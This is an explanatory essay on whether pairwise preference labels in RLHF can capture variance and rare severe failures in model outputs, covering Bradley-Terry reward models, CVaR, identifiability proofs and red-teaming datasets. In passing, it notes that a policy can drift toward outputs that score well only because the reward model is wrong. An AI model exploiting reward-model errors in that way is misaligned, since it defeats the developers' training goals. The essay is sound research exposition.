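# Can pairwise human preference labels capture variance and tail risk in model behaviour?

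## Preference labels, reward models and the meanings of spread

A pairwise preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better. Developers of large language models collect these labels because people can usually pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write a good one themselves. They use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that adjust a model towards the kind of output people prefer.

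Each preference label compares two outputs, but users see many outputs over time and have reason to care about how much the quality varies and how bad the rare failures are. A model that helps nearly everyone but seriously harms one user in a thousand may be a worse product than a less helpful model that harms nobody. Developers who rely on preference labels therefore need to know whether these comparisons can capture variation and rare failures, or whether that information has to come from another source.

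### From labels to a trained model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. The software that runs the model draws one output at random according to these probabilities. This is called a sampled output, and a second draw for the same prompt will often differ. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a set of probabilities, and they write π(y | x) for the probability of output y given prompt x.

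*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good human-written answers. They then sample outputs from the model, ask raters to compare them, and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the fine-tuned model towards higher-scoring outputs.

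Each pairwise label carries little information. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering, the other says light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff", and the rater picks the first. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The researchers still reduced those grades to a binary signal before they trained the reward model. A label also doesn't show whether the chosen answer was good, since both answers may have been wrong.

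Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of output A for prompt x, then the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the labelled pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

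Developers have tried training reward models on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. For Llama 2, Meta used a loss term that pushed scores further apart when the rater's preference was stronger. Lambert reports that Meta dropped this term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

With a reward model in hand, the developers train the policy π to maximise

E_x [ E_y [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ],

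where x ranges over the training prompts and y over the policy's own outputs for each prompt. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, which is usually the model as it stood after the first stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π comes to favour outputs that π₀ rarely produces. The number β sets the price of each step away. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

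The first term is an average, so two policies with the same average reward and the same penalty count as equally good, even if one is dependable and the other mixes excellent outputs with terrible ones.

Learned reward models are now one of several sources of feedback. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends checking answers with a program wherever possible, as with a mathematical result or a software test, which leaves learned reward models for open-ended qualities such as helpfulness. Many teams also collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its scores from a public reward model and uses only the prompts from an older preference dataset. Any human judgment that reaches the policy this way comes from the data used to train the public reward model.

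### Three quantities that share the name "variance"

Papers on reward models use "variance" to mean at least three different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Policy spread is the variation in quality across the outputs that a policy produces. For example, a chatbot asked for a pancake recipe on ten different days might give nine fine recipes and one that calls for a cup of salt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a version of policy spread that they call "reward variance", the variance of the reward model's score over outputs that the policy samples for one prompt. They note that it equals half the expected squared difference in score between two independent samples. Labelled preference pairs often consist of two samples from one policy, but a binary label records only the direction of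 the difference between them, and calculating reward variance requires its size.

Razin and colleagues prove that when reward variance is low, the policy improves very slowly during training, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. A developer may therefore want a wide spread of rewards at the start of training but very little spread in the finished product.

Rater disagreement is variation between people who judge the same output. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words on factors to consider, the other is 53 words calling it a matter of taste, and raters split over which they prefer. Zhang and colleagues found substantive splits of this kind in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and in 24% of those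 in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request played a part in more than three quarters of the disagreements, and carelessness explained little.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "variance" in this sense. They point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express a split vote only by shrinking the gap between two scores. If raters divide three to one, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1. The model would fit the same gap if every rater found one output slightly better but chose the other by mistake a quarter of the time. They propose a reward model with a separate variance for each output, but prove that pairwise labels alone cannot determine its values.

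Reward uncertainty comes from a shortage of data. A developer might fit five reward models to the same labels, each from a different random start. If almost all the labels came from English requests about cooking and travel, the models might well give five very different scores to a letter in Welsh about a dispute with a landlord. This variation has nothing to do with the people who wrote the letter or those who would judge it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, calls it epistemic uncertainty. The most common way to estimate it is to fit several reward models and take the standard deviation of their scores.

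A standard decomposition, which *RewardUQ* applies to preference labels, helps to keep the quantities apart. Let X be a prompt with two fixed outputs, Y the label, and θ the parameters of the reward model. Then

Var[Y | X] = Var_θ( E[Y | X, θ] ) + E_θ( Var[Y | X, θ] ).

The first term is uncertainty about the reward model, and more labels will shrink it. The second is the randomness, including differences between raters, that would remain in the label even if the developers knew the right parameters. Policy spread appears in neither term, because the formula holds the two outputs fixed. If an answer is so harmful that every rater rejects it and every reward model gives it a confidently low score, both terms are close to zero, even though the policy may still produce that answer once in every thousand runs.

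### Rare samples and rare prompts

Tail risk is the probability and severity of a policy's worst outputs. A bad output can be rare because the policy seldom produces it for a given prompt, or because few users send the prompt that leads to it.

Refusals of harmful requests show the first pattern. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models given the same prompt repeatedly sometimes switched between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random sampling setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A tester who sees one refusal therefore learns little about how often the model would refuse such a prompt.

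Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure both patterns. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows some unwanted behaviour, and they find many queries where it is below 1% but not zero. They then look at how this probability varies from query to query. Its 99.99th percentile, for instance, indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of 10,000 queries will be. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries runs once is

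1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 1,000 queries at a probability of 0.001 each, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Small risks on single prompts can therefore make a failure likely across a day's traffic. The overall failure rate would be the same if one prompt in 1,000 failed every time and the rest were perfectly safe. Resampling an ordinary prompt would eventually produce a failure in the first case, but never in the second, where only the one bad prompt fails.

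### Two models and three measures

In an invented example, one model always produces outputs with a true score of 0. The true score is an output's actual value to the people it affects, which developers cannot observe directly. A second model scores +1 on 999 of every 1,000 outputs, but the remaining output is a failure that scores −2,000. One failure therefore cancels the benefit of 2,000 ordinary outputs. Both models answer the same prompt every time, so the failure comes from repeated sampling rather than a change of prompt.

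The score Z of a random output from the second model has mean 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−2,000) = −1.001, slightly worse than the steady model's mean of 0.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(Z) = E[ (Z − E[Z])² ].

The second model has a variance of about 4,000, or a standard deviation of about 63, while the steady model has a variance of 0. Variance ignores direction, though. A model that scored −1 nearly always and +2,000 once in a thousand outputs would have the same variance as the second model, but nobody would call its rare outputs dangerous.

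A quantile looks at one end of the distribution. The α-quantile is the smallest score z that at least a fraction α of outputs fall at or below:

q_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }.

At α = 1%, the second model's quantile is +1, because the failure makes up only a tenth of the worst 1% of outputs and ordinary good answers make up the rest. The quantile would still be +1 if the failure were a thousand times worse. Banks call this quantity "value at risk", and critics have long objected that it does not reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold.

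Conditional value at risk (CVaR) answers that objection by averaging over the whole of the worst fraction α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) built a method for choosing investment portfolios around it. For scores, where low values are bad, the general formula from Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, is the average of all the quantiles below α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(Z) du.

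In the example, the worst 1% of outputs consists of 0.1% failures and 0.9% ordinary answers, so the CVaR at 1% is (0.001 × (−2,000) + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = −199.1. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. Acerbi and Tasche show that this can give the wrong value when many outcomes are identical. Here the quantile is +1 and every output is at or below +1, so the shortcut returns the overall mean of −1.0 instead of −199.1.

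It also matters which outputs go into the average, because a measure of the tail over each prompt's samples can miss a tail over prompts altogether. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train policies to raise CVaR, computing it for each prompt separately before averaging over prompts. If every prompt carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, this gives −199.1. If one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do, it gives 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−2,000) = −1.001, which is the mean.

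At a failure score of −2,000, the steady model has both the higher mean and the higher CVaR. When the failure is milder, the two measures can rank the models differently. If the failure scores −L, the second model's mean is 0.999 − 0.001L, which is below 0 only when L exceeds 999. Its CVaR at 1% is (0.009 − 0.001L) / 0.01, which is below 0 once L exceeds 9.

| Failure score | Mean of second model | CVaR at 1% of second model | Better model on the mean | Better model on CVaR |
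|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.99 | +0.4 | Second | Second |
| −100 | +0.90 | −9.1 | Second | Steady |
| −2,000 | −1.0 | −199.1 | Steady | Steady |

Two people could agree on every fact about both models in the middle row and still choose differently, because they disagree about how much weight the worst 1% of outputs deserves. Choosing well between the models thus requires estimates of L and of how often the failure occurs, as well as a view on how much risk is tolerable. Can pairwise preference labels convey how severe a failure is, so that a reward model scores it near −2,000 and not near −5? And can they convey how often it happens, or how much spread people are willing to accept?

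## What labels on single outputs reveal

A rater who compares an ordinary answer with a harmful failure will nearly always reject the failure, so labels can show that the failure is worse. A developer choosing between the steady model and the second model also needs to know how much worse the failure is.

### Order and scale

Economists call a score ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning. Scores of 1, 0 and −5 carry the same ordinal information as scores of 1, 0 and −2,000, because both rank the same three outputs in the same order. A score is cardinal if the sizes of the gaps also have meaning, so one gap can be 2,000 times another. Temperature in Celsius is cardinal, even though its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

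*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with uncertain outcomes. A safe action always scores 0, while a risky action has equal chances of a win and a loss of −10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has a mean of +0.5 and is better. If the win is worth 9, its mean is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, raters who compare single outcomes without error will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so no number of these labels can show which action is better.

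Mistakes can help, oddly enough. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what a learner could recover about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds. They study trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and the return, which is the total reward along a trajectory. (A language model's whole output can count as one trajectory, with its score as the return.) If raters always choose the trajectory with the higher return, their choices give an order and little else. If raters choose with Boltzmann noise, which is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, their choices also give the gaps. With unlimited data every pair comes up many times, so the learner can find the exact probability P that raters prefer the first trajectory. The gap then follows from

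G₁ − G₂ = (1/c) · log( P / (1 − P) ),

where c is a known constant for how consistently the raters choose. Perfect raters would pick the better output 100% of the time whether the gap was 1 or 2,000. Raters who slip more often on close pairs give away how close each pair is.

This works only if raters' slips follow the assumed curve, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps. Suppose raters choose the second model's ordinary answer over a steady answer 73.1% of the time, and a steady answer over the failure 99.9% of the time. On the logistic curve, the second gap is 6.9 times the first. If the noise followed a normal distribution instead, the same choice rates would make the second gap only 5.0 times the first, so the ratio depends on which curve the developer assumes.

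### How lotteries fix a scale

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get a cardinal scale without assuming anything about mistakes. They considered choices between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The worst outcome is given a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. The value of a third outcome is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

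The same method would settle the two-model example. A person would choose between a steady answer for certain and a lottery that gives the failure with probability p and an ordinary answer from the second model otherwise. If the steady answer scores 0, the ordinary answer 1 and the failure −L, the person is indifferent when (1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 0, or L = (1 − p) / p. If they refuse the lottery at a risk of 1 in 1,000 but accept it at 1 in 3,000, their L lies between 999 and 2,999.

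Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences over lotteries of trajectories determine the returns up to a choice of zero point and unit, which is much more than error-free comparisons of single trajectories can determine. Boltzmann noise in the comparisons would also fix the unit, but only because the returns would be measured relative to the noise.

| Kind of data | What unlimited data would fix | Could it separate a failure at −5 from one at −2,000? |
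|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, raters never err | Order | No |
| Single outputs, raters err on a known logistic curve | Order and gaps | In principle |
| Lotteries, raters never err | Order and ratios of gaps | Yes |

Raters usually see two sampled outputs and no probabilities, although a developer could ask them to compare lotteries. Ordinary preference data therefore belong in the second row at best, and the scale depends entirely on the pattern of raters' mistakes.

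### A gap measures how reliably raters choose

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the probability that raters prefer one output to the other, provided that some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities. If none can, the fit converges to the closest match, as measured by KL divergence. Either way, the target is a set of choice rates, and two pairs of outputs with the same choice rate should get the same score gap.

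Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use two pairs of answers to illustrate the problem. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better answer almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

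They also prove that no training algorithm limited to ordinal labels can find the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. Suppose one model corrects a critical medical error on the first of three prompts, an improvement worth 100, and a second model does slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 each. The labels favour the second model on two prompts out of three, though the first is far more valuable overall. Training does make trade-offs of this kind. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, the average loss fell but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they began with.

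As a remedy, they asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on binary choices. The first model had the obvious advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, and the raters didn't have to spend any money. Still, if Bradley-Terry gaps already tracked how much people cared, the improvement should have been much smaller.

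A gap can also be too small because raters missed the flaw. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × true gap,

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format, and attention depends on how easily raters can spot the relevant difference. A pair may split the vote because the outputs are about equally good, or because one of them has a serious flaw that few raters notice. Xing proves that choice rates alone can't separate the two explanations. For any set of true scores whatever, some combination of attention and defaults would produce exactly the observed rates, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

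### The failure in the two-model example

Even if raters notice everything and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for the true scores, rare failures barely change the win rate. When a developer compares random outputs from the second model with outputs from the steady model, an ordinary answer from the second model wins with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and a failure practically never wins. Since 99.9% of the second model's outputs are ordinary, its win rate is 0.999 × 73.1%, or 73.0%, compared with 73.1% if it never failed.

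The failure lowers the win rate by only 0.073 percentage points. With n comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.73 × 0.27 / n), so the drop reaches two standard errors when n is about 1.5 million. Even then, the developer would learn only that the model loses slightly too often, not how bad the failure was. A failure that scored −5 would win 0.7% of its comparisons, which adds 0.0007 percentage points to the overall win rate. Distinguishing it from a failure that scored −2,000 would take about 18 billion comparisons.

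Unlike this calculation, a reward model receives the text of each output, so it can learn a separate score for the failure. In 100,000 comparisons, the failure would appear about 100 times. Its score depends on how often raters prefer a steady answer, which scores 0. If they prefer the steady answer 99.9% of the time, the best-fitting score for the failure is log(0.001 / 0.999), or about −6.9. If they mistakenly choose the failure 1% of the time, it is about −4.6.

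A slip rate of 1% may be too low. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which simulates crowds of raters, cites an earlier study with human error rates of 12% to 37%, though raters presumably make fewer mistakes when one output is an obvious failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because human error doesn't fall to zero even when the difference is extreme. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so raters would reject the failure at most 95% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would give it a score of about −2.9. Christiano and colleagues included the random answers in their formula, which removes this artificial limit on the score. However, the labels still can't distinguish one very large gap from another, because all of them predict the same choice rate of 95%.

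The next table shows how the second model would look to a developer who relied on these learned scores.

| How often raters reject the failure | Learned score of failure | Learned mean of second model | Learned CVaR at 1% of second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −2.9 | +1.00 | +0.61 |
| 99% | −4.6 | +0.99 | +0.44 |
| 99.9% | −6.9 | +0.99 | +0.21 |
| True values | −2,000 | −1.0 | −199.1 |

The steady model scores 0 on both measures, so the second model looks better in each of the first three rows. Switching from the mean to CVaR doesn't change this, because the failure's learned score is too mild to outweigh the ordinary answers in the worst 1%. CVaR would favour the steady model only if that score fell below −9, which would require raters to wrongly choose the failure no more than about once in 8,100 comparisons. A learned score of −2,000 would require fewer than one mistake in 10⁸⁶⁸ comparisons.

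With only 100 comparisons, there may be no mistakes. The best-fitting gap is then infinite, and the gap the reward model learns depends on details such as when training stops. The best-fitting gap would also be infinite for an obvious spelling error that nobody preferred, so a very large learned gap is no better as evidence of severity.

### Chains of comparisons

Perhaps raters could compare a good answer with the failure indirectly, through a chain of outputs in which each is slightly worse than the one before. If each step had a true gap of 2, raters would choose the better output 88% of the time, which is well within the range where choice rates are informative. A thousand such steps would add up to a gap of 2,000.

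Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give a mathematical argument for comparing outputs that are close in quality. The slope of the logistic curve at a gap of d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.105 at a gap of 2 but only 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in the estimated choice rate produces a large error in the estimated gap. Earlier guarantees for methods that collect labels during training therefore required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues train in intervals and use the policy from each interval to supply the comparison answers for the next, which keeps the two outputs closer in quality. The number of samples then grows only polynomially. However, their method moves towards better outputs, while a chain of comparisons leading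 down to the failure would have to include answers that somebody had deliberately made bad.

If the Bradley-Terry model held at every step, the chain would need surprisingly few comparisons. With 100 comparisons for each of the 1,000 steps, the standard error of the total gap would be about 10, compared with a gap of 2,000. Random answers on 1% of comparisons would shrink the estimated gap by only about 2%.

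The chain still adds up how reliably raters can tell neighbouring outputs apart. If each document in a chain had one more spelling error than the last, and raters spotted the extra error 88% of the time, 1,000 steps would also reach −2,000. The final document would be tiresome to read but not dangerous. A chain from sound medical advice to lethal advice might have only a few recognisable steps, each so obvious that raters almost never judge it wrongly. The length of the chain depends on which intermediate outputs the developer happens to include.

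The gap between two outputs should be the same whether it is measured directly or added up through a third output. Xing proves that a single set of scores can reproduce the choice rates only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In Xing's example, they don't. Output A is truly better than B, which is better than C, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. Adding the first two gives a gap of 2.4 between A and C, six times the direct gap. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B above A, even though the majority of raters is right about every pair.

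Xing also finds loops of this kind, beyond what sampling noise would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. Uneven attention would produce such loops, but so could differences between the people or prompts in each comparison. Whatever the cause, no single scale fits those votes exactly, so a long chain of comparisons would give different answers depending on its route.

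Comparing outputs through a chain of labels also requires labelled pairs that connect them. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that is higher when the labelled comparisons better determine the score differences that matter at test time. They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them all on general-purpose comparisons. Two datasets that emphasised safety had low connectivity to the test set, and the models trained on them reached accuracies of 74% and 75%. The model trained on a dataset with much higher connectivity reached 78%, and the model trained on the dataset built from the same source as the test set reached 82%.

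Raters usually compare two outputs to the same prompt, so their labels don't show how outputs to different prompts compare. A developer could add 100 to every score for a request for a joke, and subtract 100 from every score for a question about drug doses, without changing any predicted label. These shifts apply equally to every policy, so they don't affect which policy has the best mean, but they do affect CVaR over the pooled outputs to all prompts because they determine which prompts fall in the worst 1%. Even perfect Bradley-Terry data for each prompt therefore wouldn't determine this kind of tail.

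### Why an average cannot express a dislike of variance

Even if a developer knew the true score of every output, the usual training objective would still average those scores, and an average of scores for single outputs cannot penalize variance.

Suppose one policy always scores 0 and another always scores 2, so neither has any variance. A third policy flips a coin before each output to decide which of the two to imitate, so its scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A developer who cared only about keeping variance low would rank the first two policies equal and the third below them. Replacing the scores 0 and 2 with other values, s(0) and s(2), and ranking the policies by their averages cannot produce this ranking, whatever the values are. The first two policies tie only if s(0) = s(2), and then the third policy's average, ½ s(0) + ½ s(2), is equal to theirs.

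CVaR also cannot be expressed as an average of values assigned to single outputs. At a level of 50%, CVaR is 0 for the policy that always scores 0, 2 for the policy that always scores 2, and 0 for their mixture, so the mixture ties with the first policy. An average that ranks a score of 2 above a score of 0 must place the mixture strictly between the two policies.

An average can still reflect caution about bad outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has a higher mean, 5.5. Averaging the square roots of the rewards reproduces this preference, since the guaranteed reward gives √5, about 2.2, and the gamble gives half of √11, about 1.7. The square root is concave, meaning each further unit of reward adds less than the one before. Economists usually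 model risk aversion with concave functions.

Whether a developer needs more than this is debatable. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. The axiom rules out a separate dislike of variance. Whitfill and Slocum assume independence in their proof that enough data on preference strength would identify the best model, so the proof doesn't cover a developer who ranks models by variance or CVaR.

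Penalising variance can have absurd results. A rule that subtracted twice the variance from the mean would give the coin-flipping policy a value of −1 and rank it below the policy that always scores 0, even though the coin-flipping policy never does worse and does better half the time. But people who use a model every day may value predictability. This is a property of the whole policy, so a rater who sees one output from each policy can't judge it.

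### Step-by-step rewards and whole outputs

Concave functions raise another difficulty when rewards arrive in steps. Reinforcement learning often uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. The return G is the sum of these rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Skalse and Abate ask whether a developer can make an agent cautious by replacing one Markovian reward with another whose return is a concave function of the original return.

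Their Theorem 2 shows that this is impossible in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the returns satisfy

G₁ = b · G₂ + a, with b > 0.

A new reward can change only the zero point and unit of the original scale, so it cannot express the nonlinear functions that economists use for risk aversion, whether exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic. This is because a cautious agent's willingness to gamble may depend on how much reward it has already collected, while a Markovian reward for the next step does not depend on past rewards.

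The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those a particular environment would never allow. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where paths branch but never rejoin and no reward follows the end of a path. Each endpoint then has only one history, so a developer can adjust the rewards to make the new return any function of the old one. Skalse and Abate give the exception little weight, because designing the new reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward might encourage different behaviour elsewhere.

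They don't apply the exception to language models, but text generation fits it when the score applies to the whole output. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each added token creates a longer text that no other sequence of tokens could have produced. The reward comes once, at the end. A developer who wants to use a concave function f can therefore replace the final score r with f(r). The two reservations are also much weaker here, because the developer knows exactly how each token changes the text and can calculate f(r) without knowing anything more about the environment.

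So the theorem doesn't prevent us from giving bad whole outputs extra weight, but the labels are still an obstacle because f depends only on the learned scores. If a spelling error and dangerous medical advice both have a learned score of −6.9, every f gives them the same value.

### Learning a quantile objective from labels

Pairwise labels can nonetheless support training on CVaR under favourable conditions, as Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, prove. In each round, their algorithm runs two policies once each and receives a binary preference between the resulting trajectories. The goal is to find the policy with the best value of

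Φ(Z) = ∫₀¹ q_u(Z) dW(u),

where Z is the reward of a whole trajectory, q_u is its u-quantile and W sets how much weight each quantile receives. Spreading all the weight evenly over the quantiles below α gives CVaR.

The algorithm estimates the rewards from the labels and how the environment behaves from the trajectories. It keeps a set of policies that might still be the best, then runs the two whose values could differ most. Its regret is the total shortfall of the policies it has tried compared with the best policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

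This is consistent with the argument about averages, because the labels are used only to learn the reward of each trajectory. Running policies shows how often each trajectory occurs. The developer chooses α, which sets how much the tail matters, so raters don't have to express an attitude to risk.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The developer knows the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. The logistic curve is one example.
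- The reward of a whole trajectory lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows how to compute.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The quantile weighting has no sudden jumps. For CVaR, its steepness is 1/α.
- The developer can compute the best policy once the rewards and the environment are known.
- The algorithm can keep running new policies and collecting new labels.

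Even then, rare failures make the problem harder. The main regret bound is proportional to 1/α, so moving from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% may take 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average shortfall. Zhao and colleagues also study a stricter version that applies the risk measure at every step. Its bound grows as the least likely states become rarer, and they construct cases where no algorithm can avoid this growth. Their experiments are small. One uses an environment with four states, three actions and six steps. Another uses a simulated running robot and calculates preferences from the robot's total reward.

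The assumed range of rewards also keeps the labels informative. With a logistic link and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, so raters choose the better trajectory at most 73.1% of the time. Rescaling the two-model example to that range would put the failure at 0, a steady answer at 0.9995 and an ordinary answer from the second model at 1. Raters would then choose the failure in more than a quarter of comparisons, and prefer the ordinary answer to the steady one only 50.01% of the time. A steeper link function could match the 73.1% preference for ordinary answers, but it would predict that raters practically never choose the failure, so their labels would again give no useful measure of how bad it is.

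## Choosing what raters compare

Developers can learn different things from raters by giving them different options. In most datasets, each option is a random sample from a model. Some developers collect failures on purpose, and others ask raters to compare whole sets of outputs. A developer could also describe two lotteries in words and ask the rater to pick one.

### Random samples

Raters usually compare outputs from the model in training or a close relative. Lambert calls such data on-policy and explains that labels are more useful when the outputs come from a closely related model, because models differ in what they typically produce. Random sampling also preserves frequencies, so a failure that makes up 0.1% of a model's outputs will make up about 0.1% of a large random sample.

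Small samples will rarely include a failure that occurs in 0.1% of outputs. The chance of at least one such failure in n outputs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.2% for a single pair, 1% for 10 outputs and, as calculated earlier, 63% for 1,000. A developer needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Preference datasets are often much larger than that. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the Anthropic dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Its first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, each between two answers. If one answer in 1,000 had been a failure, the raters would have seen about 88 failures. But the labels alone wouldn't show which answers those were, because raters reject one answer in every pair. The failures would be scattered among 44,000 rejected answers, most of them ordinary.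 To estimate how often the model fails, somebody would also have to mark each failure.

Later batches may contain fewer failures. Bai and colleagues collected some of their data with rejection sampling, in which the model generated several candidate answers, most often 16, and a reward model trained on earlier labels selected the best. A failure could reach the rater only if the reward model wrongly scored it highest or if every candidate was a failure. Labels on such failures are valuable because they correct the reward model's errors, but the number of failures in the data no longer indicates how often the model fails.

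### Deliberately collected failures

In red-teaming, people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The first batch of HH-RLHF includes 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, nearly as many as for helpfulness. At each turn of a conversation, the rater chose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. Conversations therefore tended to become more harmful, which gave raters a wide range of harmful answers to compare.

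In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from red-team prompts, many from Anthropic's collection. They generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, at a high temperature of 1.5 to make the answers more varied. Raters checked every answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it unsafe if it posed a risk in any of them. Of the 333,963 judgments in the larger version of the dataset, 55% are "unsafe".

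With such a high share of failures, raters can often compare one failure with another. If every prompt carried the same one-in-a-thousand risk, both answers in a random pair would be failures only once in a million pairs. At a failure rate of 55%, both would be failures in at least 31% of pairs. A reward model needs these comparisons to learn that instructions for a bomb are worse than an insult, since both would lose to almost any ordinary answer.

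Ji and colleagues also asked raters to rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine is helpful to someone who asks for one, but also extremely harmful. With a single label, the rater would have to weigh one quality against the other, and nobody could later tell how they had done it. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other.

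The "unsafe" mark shows whether even the better answer was acceptable, which no ranking shows. In *BeaverTails*, raters agreed on 82% of safety marks but only 61% of harmlessness comparisons. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also labels the severity of each unsafe answer, from minor to severe. A classifier trained on these labels identified the severity level with 85% accuracy. The levels only rank severity, so they don't show how many minor harms would be as bad as one severe harm.

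### What enrichment does to the fitted model

Raising the share of failures in a dataset is called enrichment, and it removes information about how often failures naturally occur. Suppose a model's natural failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. In a dataset where 55.36% of answers are unsafe, the odds are 1.24 to 1, about 1,240 times higher. If the natural rate had been 1 in 100,000, the red team could have produced the same dataset by working longer. A developer could undo the enrichment by knowing how much more likely a failure was to enter the dataset than a safe answer, but nobody knows this when people have written the prompts to provoke failures.

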